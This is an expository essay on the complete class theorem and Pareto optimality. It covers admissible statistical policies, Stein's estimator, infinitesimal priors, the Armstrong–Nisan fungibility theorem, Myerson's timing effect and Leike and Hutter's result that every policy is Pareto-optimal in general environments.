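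Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell showed in 1953 that if a convex set is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary, every Pareto-optimal point is a limit of points with strictly positive supporting weightings. For example, forecasts of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and so on all have positive supporting priors, and their limit is 0 per cent.

Che and colleagues prove that every such limit is also Pareto-optimal when there are two criteria, but with three or more it may not be. Their counterexample, adapted from Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell, has three people. The available options include the points of a circular arc on which the third person always gets 0. The arc starts at K = (0, 1, 0) and passes through points such as (0.28, 0.96, 0). Another option is V = (0, 1, 1), and people can mix all of these.

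Weights of 0.28, 0.96 and 0.02 support the point (0.28, 0.96, 0). Its weighted total is 1, while V's is 0.98 and no other point on the arc reaches 1. Points closer to K also have positive supporting weightings, but the weights on the first and third people have to shrink as the points approach K, and at K itself both are zero. V is a Pareto improvement on K, because it gives the third person 1 instead of 0 and leaves the others no worse off.

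Che and colleagues showed that a point in a closed convex set is Pareto-optimal if and only if it is left after some sequence of rounds, each with its own weighting. Each round keeps only the points with the highest weighted total among those left from the round before. Any weighting may contain zeros except the last, which must be strictly positive. The sequence never needs more rounds than there are criteria.

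For the trader, putting all the weight on a dry summer in the first round leaves both kinds of ice cream. With equal weights in the second round, ordinary ice cream scores 11 and the kind with the cardboard boxes scores 10, so the latter drops out. For the forecaster, putting all the weight on tails in the first round leaves only the forecast of 0 per cent, so no second round is needed. In the three-person example, K and V tie when all the weight is on the second person, and any positive weighting in the second round chooses V.

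The later weightings act as tie-breakers, which are also needed in the 2026 post on reflective stability. No single list of ordinary numbers can express the priorities of an agent that chooses this way, because the first weighting always overrides the second. Che and colleagues also show how to combine the rounds into one nonlinear welfare function. For each weighting in the sequence, it computes the weighted total of an alternative's gains over the chosen point, and the function's value is the lowest of these totals. The chosen point maximises the function, but as with the newspapers, we have to know the choice before we can write the function down.

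### When the list of environments never ends

The forecaster had only two environments, but statisticians usually have infinitely many, because the unknown quantity could be any number in some range. Duanmu and Roy prove that every admissible policy is still a Bayes rule if the environments form a compact set and each policy's risk changes continuously from one environment to the next. A range of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints.

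Removing one endpoint is enough to make the result fail. Suppose a coin's probability of heads, θ, can be any number greater than 0 and at most 1. A statistician sees one toss and estimates θ under squared-error loss. One policy is to estimate 0 whatever the toss shows. This policy isn't optimal under any prior, because the best estimate under squared error is the average value of θ given the observation, and an average of positive numbers is positive.

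Yet the policy is admissible. An alternative that gives a positive number after tails does worse when θ is tiny, because the coin then nearly always lands tails. An alternative that gives 0 after tails and b after heads changes the risk by θb(b − 2θ), which is positive when θ is below b/2, so it also does worse for small θ. Duanmu and Roy use a version of this example in which the environments do form a compact set but the risk jumps at one end, so compactness without continuity isn't enough either.

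The loss function matters here. *Bayes with No Shame* discusses a forecaster who uses the observed frequency of heads as the forecast for the next toss, when θ lies strictly between 0 and 1. After five tails in a row, the forecast is 0 per cent. Logarithmic loss gives an infinite penalty if an event forecast at 0 per cent happens. The policy therefore has infinite risk for every θ, because any such coin can produce five tails and then a head. Adding half a head and half a tail to the counts is a Pareto improvement, and gives a forecast of about 8 per cent after five tails. That rule comes from a proper prior, one with finite total weight.

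An infinite set of policies can cause a different failure. Duanmu and Roy give a problem with one environment, in which the agent chooses any number above 0 and up to 1, and its loss is that number. Halving any choice gives a smaller loss, so no policy is admissible. Wald's infinite versions of the theorem avoid such cases by imposing compactness and continuity conditions on the losses and risks, but these conditions also exclude one of the most familiar problems in statistics.

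### Estimating a mean

Suppose we measure a quantity θ that could be any real number, and our instrument gives a reading x that is normally distributed around θ with variance 1. (With several readings, we would use their mean, which has a smaller variance, and the same argument would apply.) The obvious policy is to report x, and its risk under squared error is 1 whatever θ is.

For a Bayesian whose prior is normal with mean 0 and variance k², the best estimate is the reading x multiplied by k²/(k² + 1). Extreme readings are more likely to include a large error, so the Bayesian pulls them back towards zero. With k = 3, the multiplier is 0.9 and the risk is 0.81 + 0.01θ². This risk is lower than that of reporting x when θ is within about 4.4 of zero and higher outside that range, so neither policy is a Pareto improvement on the other.

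As k grows, the multiplier approaches 1 and the Bayesian's estimate approaches x. But no proper prior makes x itself the best estimate, so reporting x is a limit of Bayes rules but not a Bayes rule. We also get x as the estimate if we give equal weight to all intervals of the same length on the number line. The total weight is then infinite, so we can't scale the weights to sum to 1 and treat them as probabilities. Statisticians call such a weighting an *improper* prior. A policy that minimises the expected loss after each observation under an improper prior is a *generalised Bayes* rule.

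Despite having no proper prior, reporting x is admissible. The standard argument, Blyth's method, uses the whole series of normal priors.

1. Under the prior with variance k², the best possible average risk is k²/(k² + 1). Reporting x averages 1, so no policy can beat it by more than 1/(k² + 1).
2. Suppose some policy were a Pareto improvement. Risks vary continuously here, so it would save at least a fixed amount over some short interval of values of θ.
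3. When k is large, the prior gives that interval a probability of roughly a constant divided by k. The average saving is therefore at least another constant divided by k.
4. For large enough k, this is more than 1/(k² + 1), which contradicts the first step.

The argument works because the possible saving shrinks faster than the probability of the interval. Reporting exactly x isn't optimal under any prior in the series, but that doesn't matter as long as the saving is small enough.

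Duanmu and Roy survey how far such results extend. Under certain conditions on the observations and the loss, every admissible policy is a limit of Bayes rules. Under stricter conditions, which cover many standard statistical models, every admissible policy is generalised Bayes. They warn that improper priors can lead to paradoxes that ordinary probabilities avoid. A policy can also be a limit of Bayes rules, or generalised Bayes, without being admissible.

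### Three or more quantities

Charles Stein found the most famous example of this in 1956. Suppose we want to estimate d unrelated quantities, take one reading of each, and add up the squared errors. Reporting the readings as the estimates has a risk of d in every environment. This rule is both a limit of Bayes rules and generalised Bayes, for the same reasons as before, but it is admissible only when d is 1 or 2.

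In 1961 Willard James and Stein published a simple Pareto improvement. It multiplies every reading by

1 − (d − 2)/|x|²,

where |x|² is the sum of the squared readings. To see why this works, replace d − 2 with an unknown number c. Expanding the squared error and integrating by parts gives a risk of

d − [2c(d − 2) − c²] · E[1/|x|²],

where E stands for the expected value. The bracket is largest when c = d − 2, which gives a risk of d − (d − 2)² · E[1/|x|²]. With three or more quantities this is always below d. With two quantities the bracket becomes −c², so no value of c helps.

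If all the true values are zero, the James–Stein risk is exactly 2, compared with 10 for reporting the readings of ten quantities. The improvement shrinks as the true values move away from zero but never disappears. If the squares of the ten true values add up to 90, for example, it is still at least 0.64. The improvement is in the total error, and the estimate of a particular quantity may get worse.

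Whether Blyth's method works depends on the number of quantities, d. Under the normal prior, no policy can beat the readings by more than d/(k² + 1) on average, and the probability of a small region shrinks like 1/kᵈ. The argument needs this probability to shrink more slowly than the bound. It does when d = 1, but when d is three or more it shrinks faster and the argument fails. Duanmu and Roy say that these priors also settle the case of two quantities, but there both numbers shrink like 1/k², so the proof seems to need a different series of priors. It is well established, however, that the readings are admissible in that case.

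A statistician who reports ten readings may therefore look like a Bayesian with a very flat prior and still miss a Pareto improvement. In finite problems, positive weights everywhere rule this out. An improper prior also gives positive weight everywhere, but two weighted totals can both be infinite, and then neither is smaller than the other.

### Infinitesimal weights

Another repair keeps the prior's total at 1 but allows some weights to be *infinitesimal*, meaning positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematical logic, defines such numbers rigorously and preserves the usual rules of arithmetic. Two results use them, with slightly different conclusions.

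The earlier one, by Duanmu and Roy, is about *extended admissible* policies. A policy is extended admissible if no alternative lowers its risk by at least some fixed positive amount in every environment. They prove that, among policies with finite risk, a policy is extended admissible exactly when its average risk under some prior with infinitesimals is within an infinitesimal of the lowest possible. Reporting ten readings is extended admissible even though the James–Stein rule has lower risk everywhere, because that rule's advantage falls towards zero as the true values grow. The condition in their result therefore holds for some inadmissible policies too.

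Duanmu and colleagues later proved that a policy in a convex set is admissible exactly when it has the lowest average risk, with no infinitesimal allowance, under some prior that gives every ordinary environment a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. The policy is compared only with other ordinary policies. The theorem needs no compactness or continuity, but it assumes that risks are finite and losses are bounded below. Mixing is still necessary because the set must be convex.

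The coin forecaster shows why the comparison must exclude policies that use infinitesimals. If heads has an infinitesimal weight ε, changing the forecast from 0 to q changes the expected loss by q² − 2εq, which is positive for every ordinary q above zero. So 0 per cent is the best ordinary forecast, even though heads has a positive weight. If we also allowed infinitesimal forecasts, the best would be ε, and 0 per cent would again be optimal only for someone who ruled heads out.

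Statisticians can use these priors to prove new results. The Graybill–Deal estimator combines two samples that have the same unknown mean but may differ in reliability. Duanmu and colleagues use a prior with an infinitesimal parameter to show that this estimator is admissible within a particular class of unbiased estimators, which answers a question from 1982. They also show that a version of Blyth's method with infinitesimals can in principle prove that any admissible policy is admissible.

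This restores the link between admissibility and priors, but it gives less support to the Bayesian reading of the theorem. An ordinary prior probability determines what odds a person should accept on a bet. An infinitesimal one is too small to affect any choice with an ordinary amount at stake on the other side, so it mostly breaks ties. Demski, who restricts his essay to finite problems, says the justification for Bayesianism is weaker once sets are unbounded.

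The table lists the conditions with the examples that break them.

| Condition | What can happen without it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can mix policies, or convexity holds for another reason | No weighting supports (2, 2) against (10, 1) and (1, 10) | A Pareto-optimal option maximises the smallest gain measured from its own scores |
| The agent mixes only finitely many policies | Only a zero weight on heads supports a forecast of 0 per cent | In a closed convex set, options with positive supporting weights come as close as we like, and a sequence of weightings picks out exactly the Pareto-optimal options |
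| Every weight is positive | Putting all the weight on a dry summer supports ice cream in cardboard boxes | No alternative raises every score at once |
| The set of policies doesn't allow endless improvement | An agent can always halve its loss, so no policy is Pareto-optimal | Every policy has a Pareto improvement, but none of the improvements is final |
| The environments are finite in number, or form a compact set with continuous risks | No proper prior supports reporting a single reading | Under further conditions, admissible policies are limits of Bayes rules or generalised Bayes; with mixing and finite risks, they have priors with infinitesimal weights |

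## When many separate choices force one weighting

The complete class theorem gives a weighting for a single choice, but most agents make many. In a blog post whose title begins *If you don't know the name of the game*, Stuart Armstrong drew a lesson from the same mathematics for someone with a lifetime of choices ahead. In 2013 Nisan restated his theorem in *A fungibility theorem*, where commenters argued about whether the theorem gives a person one weighting or a new one for every choice.

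### The Armstrong–Nisan theorem

Nisan wanted to give people who don't maximise expected utility a reason to start. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to people who already obey its axioms. Suppose you would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur. Any utility function that ranks the three will go against at least one of these preferences. If it ranks being a dinosaur highest, for example, following it means choosing to be a dinosaur when you would rather be a mermaid.

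Armstrong's theorem is about someone with several values, each of which gives every policy a numerical score. If the person can mix policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of these scores. As Nisan acknowledges, the proof is essentially the same as for the complete class theorem, with values in place of environments.

To apply the theorem, Nisan treats a whole life as one choice. Suppose you choose a policy today that fixes what you will do after every sequence of observations you could make, and that you can bind yourself to it and calculate it without any time or effort. Its score on each value is the amount of that value you can expect if you follow it. You can also mix two such policies, because tossing a coin today to choose between them is itself a policy. If the way you now make decisions doesn't maximise any weighting of your values, you can switch to a policy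 that does better on at least one value and worse on none.

Nisan notes that someone who maximises the same weighted sum in every decision also maximises it over their whole life. The commenters object to the reverse inference, that someone who makes a Pareto-optimal choice must use the same weighting in their next choice.

### A different weighting for each situation

Wei Dai's objection that different sets of options may need different weights applies to the global claim. Another commenter, kilobug, made the same point and added that someone who can pick new weights each time is hardly constrained in what they do.

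*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) gives a precise version of this for a planner who chooses on behalf of several people, where everyone's choices are partly random. The planner respects Pareto if any linear constraint that holds for each person's choice probabilities also holds for the planner's. For example, if each person is at least twice as likely to choose x as y, the planner must be too. This condition holds exactly when the planner's probabilities are a weighted average of the other people's, with weights that may change from menu to menu. The weights apply to choice probabilities rather than scores, but the proof again uses a separating hyperplane and again gives only local weightings.

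Nisan replied that an agent with a prior over the situations it might face can choose a rule for all of them now, and "then there is only one situation". Each rule has an expected score on each value, averaged over the situations. Nisan claimed that a rule which doesn't maximise any one weighted sum can't be Pareto-optimal in these expected scores, even if it makes a Pareto-optimal choice in every situation. The claim needs a proof, but an example makes it plausible.

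### Two days and two menus

Ana and Ben are spending a weekend together, and each activity has a pair of scores, Ana's first and Ben's second. On Saturday they can go for a walk (4, 0) or see a film (0, 1). On Sunday they can go swimming (1, 0) or go to a concert (0, 4). They can divide either day between its two activities in any proportion, so each day's menu contains every mixture of that day's two pairs.

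They decide to split each day in half. Saturday then scores (2, 0.5), which is Pareto-optimal on that day's menu because more walking would lower Ben's score and more of the film would lower Ana's. If Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's is 4, every way of dividing Saturday has the same weighted total, so the even split is among those that maximise it. Sunday scores (0.5, 2), which is also Pareto-optimal, but there the weights have to be 4 for Ana and 1 for Ben.

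| Saturday | Sunday | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half walk, half film | Half swim, half concert | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Walk | Swim | 5 | 0 |
| Walk | Concert | 4 | 4 |
| Film | Concert | 0 | 5 |
| Film | Swim | 1 | 1 |

If they walk all Saturday and go to the concert all Sunday, each of them gets 4 instead of 2.5. They could not have found this improvement by looking at one day alone, because Ben does worse on Saturday and Ana does worse on Sunday.

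The improvement is possible because the two days have different exchange rates. On Saturday Ana gains four points for every point Ben gives up, and on Sunday Ben gains four for every point Ana gives up. If they spend an extra tenth of Saturday walking and an extra tenth of Sunday at the concert, each gains 0.4 points on one day and loses 0.1 on the other. They can keep doing this until there is no film or no swimming left to replace. Every Pareto-optimal weekend therefore has a full day of walking, a full day at the concert, or both, so the friends can compromise on at most one day.

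The trader with two stalls made the same mistake. The original orders, ice cream in town and raincoats at the seaside, score 10 in total if the summer is dry and 4 if it is wet. Umbrellas in town and deckchairs at the seaside score 10 either way, so switching both orders is a Pareto improvement. The new orders also share a weighting, since any probability of a dry summer from one quarter to one half supports both.

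The example also helps with a disagreement about charity. Nisan suggests that the theorem gives small donors a good reason not to split their donations between causes, and Wei Dai asked what the theorem had to do with it. That is a fair question about a single donation. If £100 buys four units of good for one cause or one unit for another, giving £50 to each is Pareto-optimal, just as splitting Saturday is. But if the rates are reversed the following year, a donor who splits both donations does 2.5 units of good for each cause when they could have done 4. This is a reason not to split donations habitually when the rates change, but a single split donation doesn't show that someone has that habit.

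### Why the choices share a weighting

The general result is as follows.

*Suppose an agent's scores add across the situations it may face, and every criterion uses the same positive probabilities for those situations. If the agent's whole policy is Pareto-optimal in advance, a single weighting supports its choices in all of them.*

Number the situations from 1 to m, and let πₖ be the probability of situation k. Let xₖᵢ be the score on criterion i of the agent's choice in situation k. The policy's advance score on that criterion is

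Vᵢ = π₁x₁ᵢ + … + πₘxₘᵢ.

If all the situations are certain to arise, as on the weekend, we can put 1 in place of each probability.

The agent can mix policies at the outset, so the set of achievable advance scores is convex. The policy's scores are Pareto-optimal in that set, so by the complete class theorem there is a weighting w₁, …, wₙ for which the policy maximises w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ.

Now change what the agent does in situation k, and leave the rest of the policy alone. If the new choice there has scores s₁, …, sₙ, the policy's weighted total changes by

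πₖ · [w₁(s₁ − xₖ₁) + … + wₙ(sₙ − xₖₙ)].

This can't be positive, because the original policy already had the highest total. Since πₖ is positive, the bracket can't be positive either, so the new choice's weighted total is no higher than the old one's. The same argument applies to any situation and any alternative in it, so every choice the agent makes maximises the weighted total under the same weighting.

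The proof works because a policy's weighted total has a separate term for each situation, and what the agent does in one situation affects only that term. The whole sum is as large as possible exactly when each term is. In symbols, if Sₖ is the set of score lists available in situation k and w · s is the weighted total of a list s,

max of w · (π₁s₁ + … + πₘsₘ) = π₁ · max of w · s₁ + … + πₘ · max of w · sₘ,

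where each sₖ is now a whole list of scores from Sₖ. With equal weights, for example, the best total on Saturday is 4, the best on Sunday is 4, and the best for the whole weekend is 8. The doctor's policy split up in the same way when we grouped its terms by test result.

Conversely, if one positive weighting supports every choice, it also supports the whole policy, which is then Pareto-optimal in advance. The ranges of positive weights for each decision overlap, as the commenter expected, if the agent has a positive weighting for its whole policy, but friends who split both days don't have one. The commenter also suggested that two people buying a lottery ticket together could fix their weights before they see the tickets, perhaps in proportion to what each pays. Every choice would then come from the same weights, so the ranges would be guaranteed to overlap.

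As an agent faces more situations, we can say more about its weighting. Suppose Ana and Ben face a series of small choices, each between 1 point for Ana and r points for Ben, with a different r each time. A single weighting favours Ana when r is below the ratio of her weight to Ben's, and favours Ben when r is above it. If they choose Ana's point when r is 1 and Ben's points when r is 2, her weight is between one and two times his. If they also choose Ana's point when r is 1.5, her weight is at least 1.5 times his. With enough values of r, only one ratio is consistent with all the choices.

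They also can't choose Ana's point when r is 4 and Ben's when r is 1. Those choices give each of them 1 point, and swapping the choices would still give Ana 1 but give Ben 4. So they need a consistent exchange rate to follow a Pareto-optimal policy, even if they have never discussed one.

### Why the probabilities don't matter

The situations' probabilities appear in the advance scores but not in the condition that each choice has to meet, because we can divide by any positive πₖ. So although Nisan's reply uses a prior over situations, any prior that gives every situation a positive probability works.

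This may seem odd, because the probabilities can affect whether a particular change is a Pareto improvement. Suppose Ana and Ben will have only one free day, with a 90 per cent chance that it is Saturday. If they plan to split whichever day they get, their expected scores are 1.85 for Ana and 0.65 for Ben. If they plan to spend all of Saturday walking or all of Sunday at the concert, their expected scores are 3.6 and 0.4, so Ben is worse off. But they could keep the plan for Sunday and walk for five ninths of Saturday. That gives them 2 and 0.8, which is better for both than splitting whichever day they get.

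The same adjustment works in general if the agent can mix its options within each situation. Suppose that with probabilities ρₖ, replacing each choice xₖ with yₖ is a Pareto improvement. If the probabilities are πₖ instead, the agent can move from each xₖ towards yₖ by the fraction ερₖ/πₖ, where ε is a positive number small enough that no fraction is above 1. Each advance score then changes by ε times as much as before, so the move is still a Pareto improvement, but a smaller one.

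A policy that is Pareto-optimal in advance under one set of positive probabilities is thus Pareto-optimal in advance under every such set. An observer can check whether a policy is Pareto-optimal in this sense without knowing how likely the agent thinks each situation is. The observer only needs to know that the agent gives every situation a positive probability and uses the same probabilities for every criterion.

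### When the proof doesn't apply

The proof can't constrain what the agent plans to do in situations with probability zero. If Ana and Ben are certain they won't have Sunday free, their plan for Sunday doesn't affect their expected scores. The proof also assumes that the agent can change one choice without affecting the others. If Saturday's walk uses up the money for Sunday's concert, a weighting still supports the plan for the whole weekend, but the best choice on Saturday depends partly on its effect on Sunday.

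If the criteria assign different probabilities to the situations, the agent needs to multiply each criterion's weight by the probability that criterion assigns to the situation at hand, so the resulting weights can change from one situation to the next.

The assumption that scores add is harder to check. One commenter under *A fungibility theorem* described someone who can have 1,000 units of food, 1,000 units of water, or 100 units of each. In the commenter's formula, how long the person survives depends mostly on whichever is scarcer. They survive one day with 1,000 units of food or water alone, and just over 100 days with 100 units of each.

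Suppose this person has two deliveries coming, each offering those options. If both are certain to arrive, the person can choose food from one and water from the other, which will last about 1,000 days. If only one will arrive, and each is equally likely, the same choices give an expected 500 units of food and 500 of water. This expected amount is a Pareto improvement on 100 of each, but the person will get only food or only water, and will die after a day.

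Other commenters replied that someone in this position should count days survived and treat food and water only as ways of surviving. That seems right, and with survival as the criterion the person would choose 100 units of each. But it means we can't apply the theorem to just any list of things a person wants. If how much they care about one item depends on how much they have of another, a higher expected score on both may not be better for them.

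This problem is less likely to arise with environments. A dry summer and a wet one never happen together, so the trader doesn't need a supply of each. Within each kind of summer, though, the scores still have to add across the two stalls. They wouldn't if, say, the trader needed at least 10 in total to pay the rent and had no use for more.

### A rule that starts again for each prior

Wei Dai accepted that applying a Pareto-optimal procedure in advance gives one weighting for all the situations covered by a prior. But he said the same procedure might maximise a different weighted sum given a different prior, in which case the procedure as a whole would have no single weighting.

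To test this, suppose Ana and Ben will have only one free day and always choose the Pareto-optimal plan that gives them equal expected scores. If there is a 90 per cent chance that Saturday is free, they plan to spend 13/45 of a free Saturday (about 29 per cent) walking and the rest watching the film, and all of a free Sunday at the concert. Each expects a score of 1.04, and only weights of 1 for Ana and 4 for Ben support this plan. If there is instead a 90 per cent chance that Sunday is free, they plan to spend all of a free Saturday walking, and 13/45 of a free Sunday at the concert and the rest swimming. Each again expects 1.04, but the weights must now be 4 for Ana and 1 for Ben.

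So Wei Dai is right about the rule. Each plan is Pareto-optimal in advance under its own prior, but no single weighting supports both. The friends change their weights because their rule requires equal expected scores. They don't have to change them, since walking on Saturday or going to the concert on Sunday is Pareto-optimal under both priors.

Nisan replied that an agent can also have a prior over the priors it might end up with. Suppose the friends will hear on Friday which day is more likely to be free, and on Thursday they think each message is equally likely. If they follow their rule after hearing the message, each can expect a score of 1.04. Suppose they instead agree on Thursday that, whatever the message, they will walk if Saturday is free and go to the concert if Sunday is free. Their expected scores are then (3.6, 0.4) after one message and (0.4, 3.6) after the other, which averages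 to 2 each. So if they wait until Friday to use the rule, they miss a Pareto improvement.

If they use it on Thursday, they find the better plan. Averaging the two possible priors gives each day a probability of one half, and with that prior the rule selects the walk and the concert. The two priors can be treated as two more situations, so the earlier proof applies to them.

This reply only covers priors that the agent thinks it might come to have. If Ana and Ben never considered the second forecast possible, what they would have done after hearing it doesn't make either of them worse off. Wei Dai's point still holds for these purely hypothetical priors. He anticipated the response that in real life we have only one prior, and said the example still shows that a Pareto-optimal procedure need not work by maximising expected utility. An agent with one starting prior can act as if it has one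 weighting, even though its procedure would have produced a different weighting from a different prior.

He also questioned whether the weights help an agent choose. If an agent has to find an acceptable choice before it can calculate the weights that support it, maximising the weighted sum afterwards just gives it the same choice. He had in mind bargaining rules such as John Nash's. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, found that these rules can't be read as maximising any one von Neumann–Morgenstern preference. Nisan and Wei Dai agreed that an agent's policy can maximise an expected value without the agent calculating one.

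Nisan later added a note to the post accepting that a policy's Pareto improvements depend on the beliefs used to judge it, and that it isn't clear whether to use past or present beliefs. Ana and Ben can both do better than their rule on Thursday, but once they have heard Friday's message, they can't both do better than the plan the rule gives them.

### Myerson and the timing effect

Myerson (1981) had already studied how this kind of timing affects group decisions, in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. The paper covers social choice functions, which are rules for choosing from a set of possibilities how well off each person will be. The sets are convex and *comprehensive*. A set is comprehensive, roughly, if people can always throw away some of their welfare.

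His first theorem uses a linearity condition. If F is the rule, S and T are two possible sets, and S will arise with probability λ, the standard form of the condition is

F(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T).

On the left, the group makes a plan before it knows which set it will face. On the right, it waits to find out, and we average the results. A linear rule gives each person the same expected welfare either way. Myerson proved that a linear rule whose choices are Pareto-optimal must be utilitarian, here meaning that it maximises the same weighted sum in every problem. The weights don't have to be equal. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) describe the Pareto condition as weak, meaning it requires only that no alternative makes everyone better off.

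We can derive this from the argument about separate choices. If we combine any finite number of problems into one, with each equally likely, then by linearity the group's choice in the combined problem is the average of its choices in the separate ones. The combined choice is at least weakly Pareto-optimal, so some weighting supports it, and the same weighting must support each separate choice. For infinitely many problems, we scale the weightings to sum to 1, so that the weightings supporting each choice form a closed subset of a compact set. Any finite number of these subsets have a member in common, so by compactness some weighting belongs to all of them and supports every choice.

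Nisan assumed that the agent's whole policy is Pareto-optimal when judged in advance. Myerson's theorem reaches the same conclusion by assuming that the agent's rule makes Pareto-optimal choices in every problem, including the combined ones, and that timing doesn't affect those choices. The theorem therefore also applies to the rules Wei Dai described, which give an answer for every prior. Such a rule can change its weights between priors only if its choices depend on timing.

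A single weighting doesn't settle which option to choose when several tie. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal weights and divide 1 point in one problem and 2 points in another. Giving the 1 point to Ana and the 2 points to Ben maximises the weighted sum both times, but this rule isn't linear. A linear rule would have to give each person the same expected points from dividing 1 point as from a half chance of dividing 2 points and otherwise getting nothing. This rule gives Ana 1 point in the first case and Ben an expected 1 point in the second. Bachi and Rachmilevitch showed that, for two people, the linear and weakly Paretian rules are exactly the utilitarian rules with what they call an "egalitarian tie-breaking".

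Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with a concavity condition. In its usual form, this requires only that

F(λS + (1 − λ)T) ≥ λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T) for every person,

so planning early never lowers anyone's expected welfare compared with waiting. He also assumed Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which roughly means that removing options the group wouldn't have chosen doesn't change its choice. Together these conditions leave two kinds of rule, utilitarian and egalitarian.

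Ana and Ben's equal-scores rule is egalitarian. Suppose they will have one free day, with equal chances of Saturday and Sunday. If they wait to find out which, they can get equal scores only by spending a fifth of Saturday walking or a fifth of Sunday at the concert, and each scores 0.8. If they plan ahead to spend all of Saturday walking or all of Sunday at the concert, each has an expected score of 2. But if the free day is Saturday, this plan gives Ana 4 and Ben nothing. Applying their rule again that morning would give Ben 0.8, so he would have a reason to ask for it. If they instead maximised the sum of their scores with equal weights, they would choose the walk on Saturday and the concert on Sunday whether they planned ahead or waited.

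## What counts as an environment

The argument about separate choices works because the same criteria matter in every situation. Ana and Ben both benefit from Saturday and from Sunday, so either of them can regain on one day what they give up on the other. When the criteria are environments, whether two choices share any depends on how we describe the environments, which the theorem doesn't specify.

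### The medical test with four environments

So far we have used two environments, one where the doctor's patient is ill and one where the patient is well. The test is positive for 90 per cent of ill patients and 20 per cent of well ones, and we have averaged each policy's score in each environment over the possible test results. We could instead count the test result as part of the environment. There are then four environments, and in each one the doctor's decision is either right or wrong.

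| Policy | Ill, tests positive | Ill, tests negative | Well, tests positive | Well, tests negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Never treat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Treat on a positive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Treat on a negative | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Of the four policies, only "treat on a negative" had a Pareto improvement. It now scores 1 in both middle columns, and no other policy does, so it no longer has one.

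Switching to "treat on a positive" gains a point in the outer columns and loses one in the middle columns. With two environments, we could use the likelihoods to weigh the gains against the losses, and the switch came out ahead for both ill and well patients, but the new table doesn't contain any likelihoods.

Allowing mixed policies doesn't create any Pareto improvements. If the doctor treats with probability a after a positive result and b after a negative one, the four scores are a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b. Any change in a or b raises one score and lowers another, so every policy is now Pareto-optimal.

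By the complete class theorem, every policy must then have a supporting weighting. For example, weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 support "treat on a negative". A doctor with these weights as a prior thinks the test is wrong four times in five. Equal weights support every policy, because each policy's four scores add up to 2.

We can also merge environments. If the doctor is sure that 30 per cent of such patients are ill, we could count "a patient of this kind" as a single environment. "Treat on a positive" then scores 0.83, and the next best policy, never treating, scores 0.7.

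| Environments | Probabilities built into the scores | Pareto-optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| One: a patient of this kind | How common the illness is, and how reliable the test is | Only "treat on a positive" |
| Two: ill or well | How reliable the test is | Those that treat every positive or no negatives |
| Four: ill or well, with each test result | None | All of them |

Splitting environments never removes a policy from the last column. A change that raises at least one score in the fine description and lowers none is also a Pareto improvement on the averages in the coarse description, as long as every result has some chance of occurring. But a Pareto improvement on the averages may lower the score in some of the environments being averaged.

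### Joining separate weightings

The same thing happens whenever each observation picks out its own environments. Let Eₓ be the set of environments in which the agent observes x. In those environments the agent's score depends only on a(x), the action it takes after x, so the policy's weighted total is

Σₓ [ Σ over i in Eₓ of wᵢ · uᵢ(a(x)) ].

Each bracket now has its own weights as well as its own action. Suppose that after each observation, some local weighting supports the agent's action. Combining these weightings into one list gives a global weighting that supports the whole policy. We can also multiply all the weights in one bracket by any positive number without changing which action is best there.

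So a global weighting exists whenever the local ones do, and requiring one rules out nothing more. The theorem still rules out some choices after a single observation. If the doctor could also give a half dose that scores 0.3 whether the patient is ill or well, tossing a coin between treating and not treating would be a Pareto improvement on it, because the coin toss scores 0.5 on average in both cases. But what the doctor does after a positive result never restricts what they can do after a negative one.

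This doesn't contradict the proof for shared criteria, which applies only when every criterion gives each situation a positive probability. "Ill, tests positive" gives a negative result zero probability, so the doctor's plan for a negative result can't make up for a mistake under that criterion.

### Removing likelihoods

In *Complete Class*, Demski proposes putting observation errors, such as a thermometer's misreadings, into the environment, which makes every likelihood 0 or 1. He points out that this is a special case of the theorem he has already proved and doesn't limit what we can express.

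Both points are correct, but in the special case the theorem implies very little about evidence. Suppose a gardener covers the plants when the thermometer reads one degree and leaves them uncovered when it reads zero, although only frost can hurt them. With likelihoods, we could show that the reverse policy is better whatever the temperature. Without them, the gardener's policy is optimal under a prior on which the thermometer usually misreads. Removing the likelihoods removes a probabilistic assumption, but it also removes the link between what an agent does after one observation and what it does after another.

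Demski also says that realistic agents have further reasons to prefer priors that are as spread out as possible. Such a prior wouldn't help the doctor, because it would give each of the four environments a weight of one quarter, which makes the test result irrelevant to whether the patient is ill.

A forum commenter had noticed the problem while explaining the theorem, and saw "a bit of weasel room" in the assumption that each possible world produces its data by a probabilistic process. Defining each world to include the observation seems to deal with this, but it makes the set of priors so large that every decision is justified by some prior.

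The commenter's example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. For any rule f that gives an output for each sequence of observations, there is a prior under which the universe ends after N steps with probability 2⁻ᴺ and the agent gets an extra reward if its last output was the one f prescribes. An agent with this prior does best by following f. The commenter concluded that the theorem isn't very interesting "unless there are few possible worlds".

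### Every policy is Pareto-optimal

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that an agent of this kind is Pareto-optimal and described Pareto-optimality as a necessary condition for being optimal. Leike and Hutter later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that every other policy is Pareto-optimal too.

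Leike and Hutter start their proof with any policy and suppose that a rival is a Pareto improvement on it. The two must act differently after some sequence of events. They then construct an environment that reproduces that sequence and afterwards gives the maximum reward forever if the agent does what the original policy prescribes, and nothing forever if it does anything else. The rival does worse there, so it isn't a Pareto improvement. The environment, which they call a "buddy environment", is computable even if the policy isn't, because a program for it only has to store one finite sequence and one action. For a doctor who treats after a negative test, "ill, tests negative" is such an environment, because a rival who doesn't treat after a negative test does worse there.

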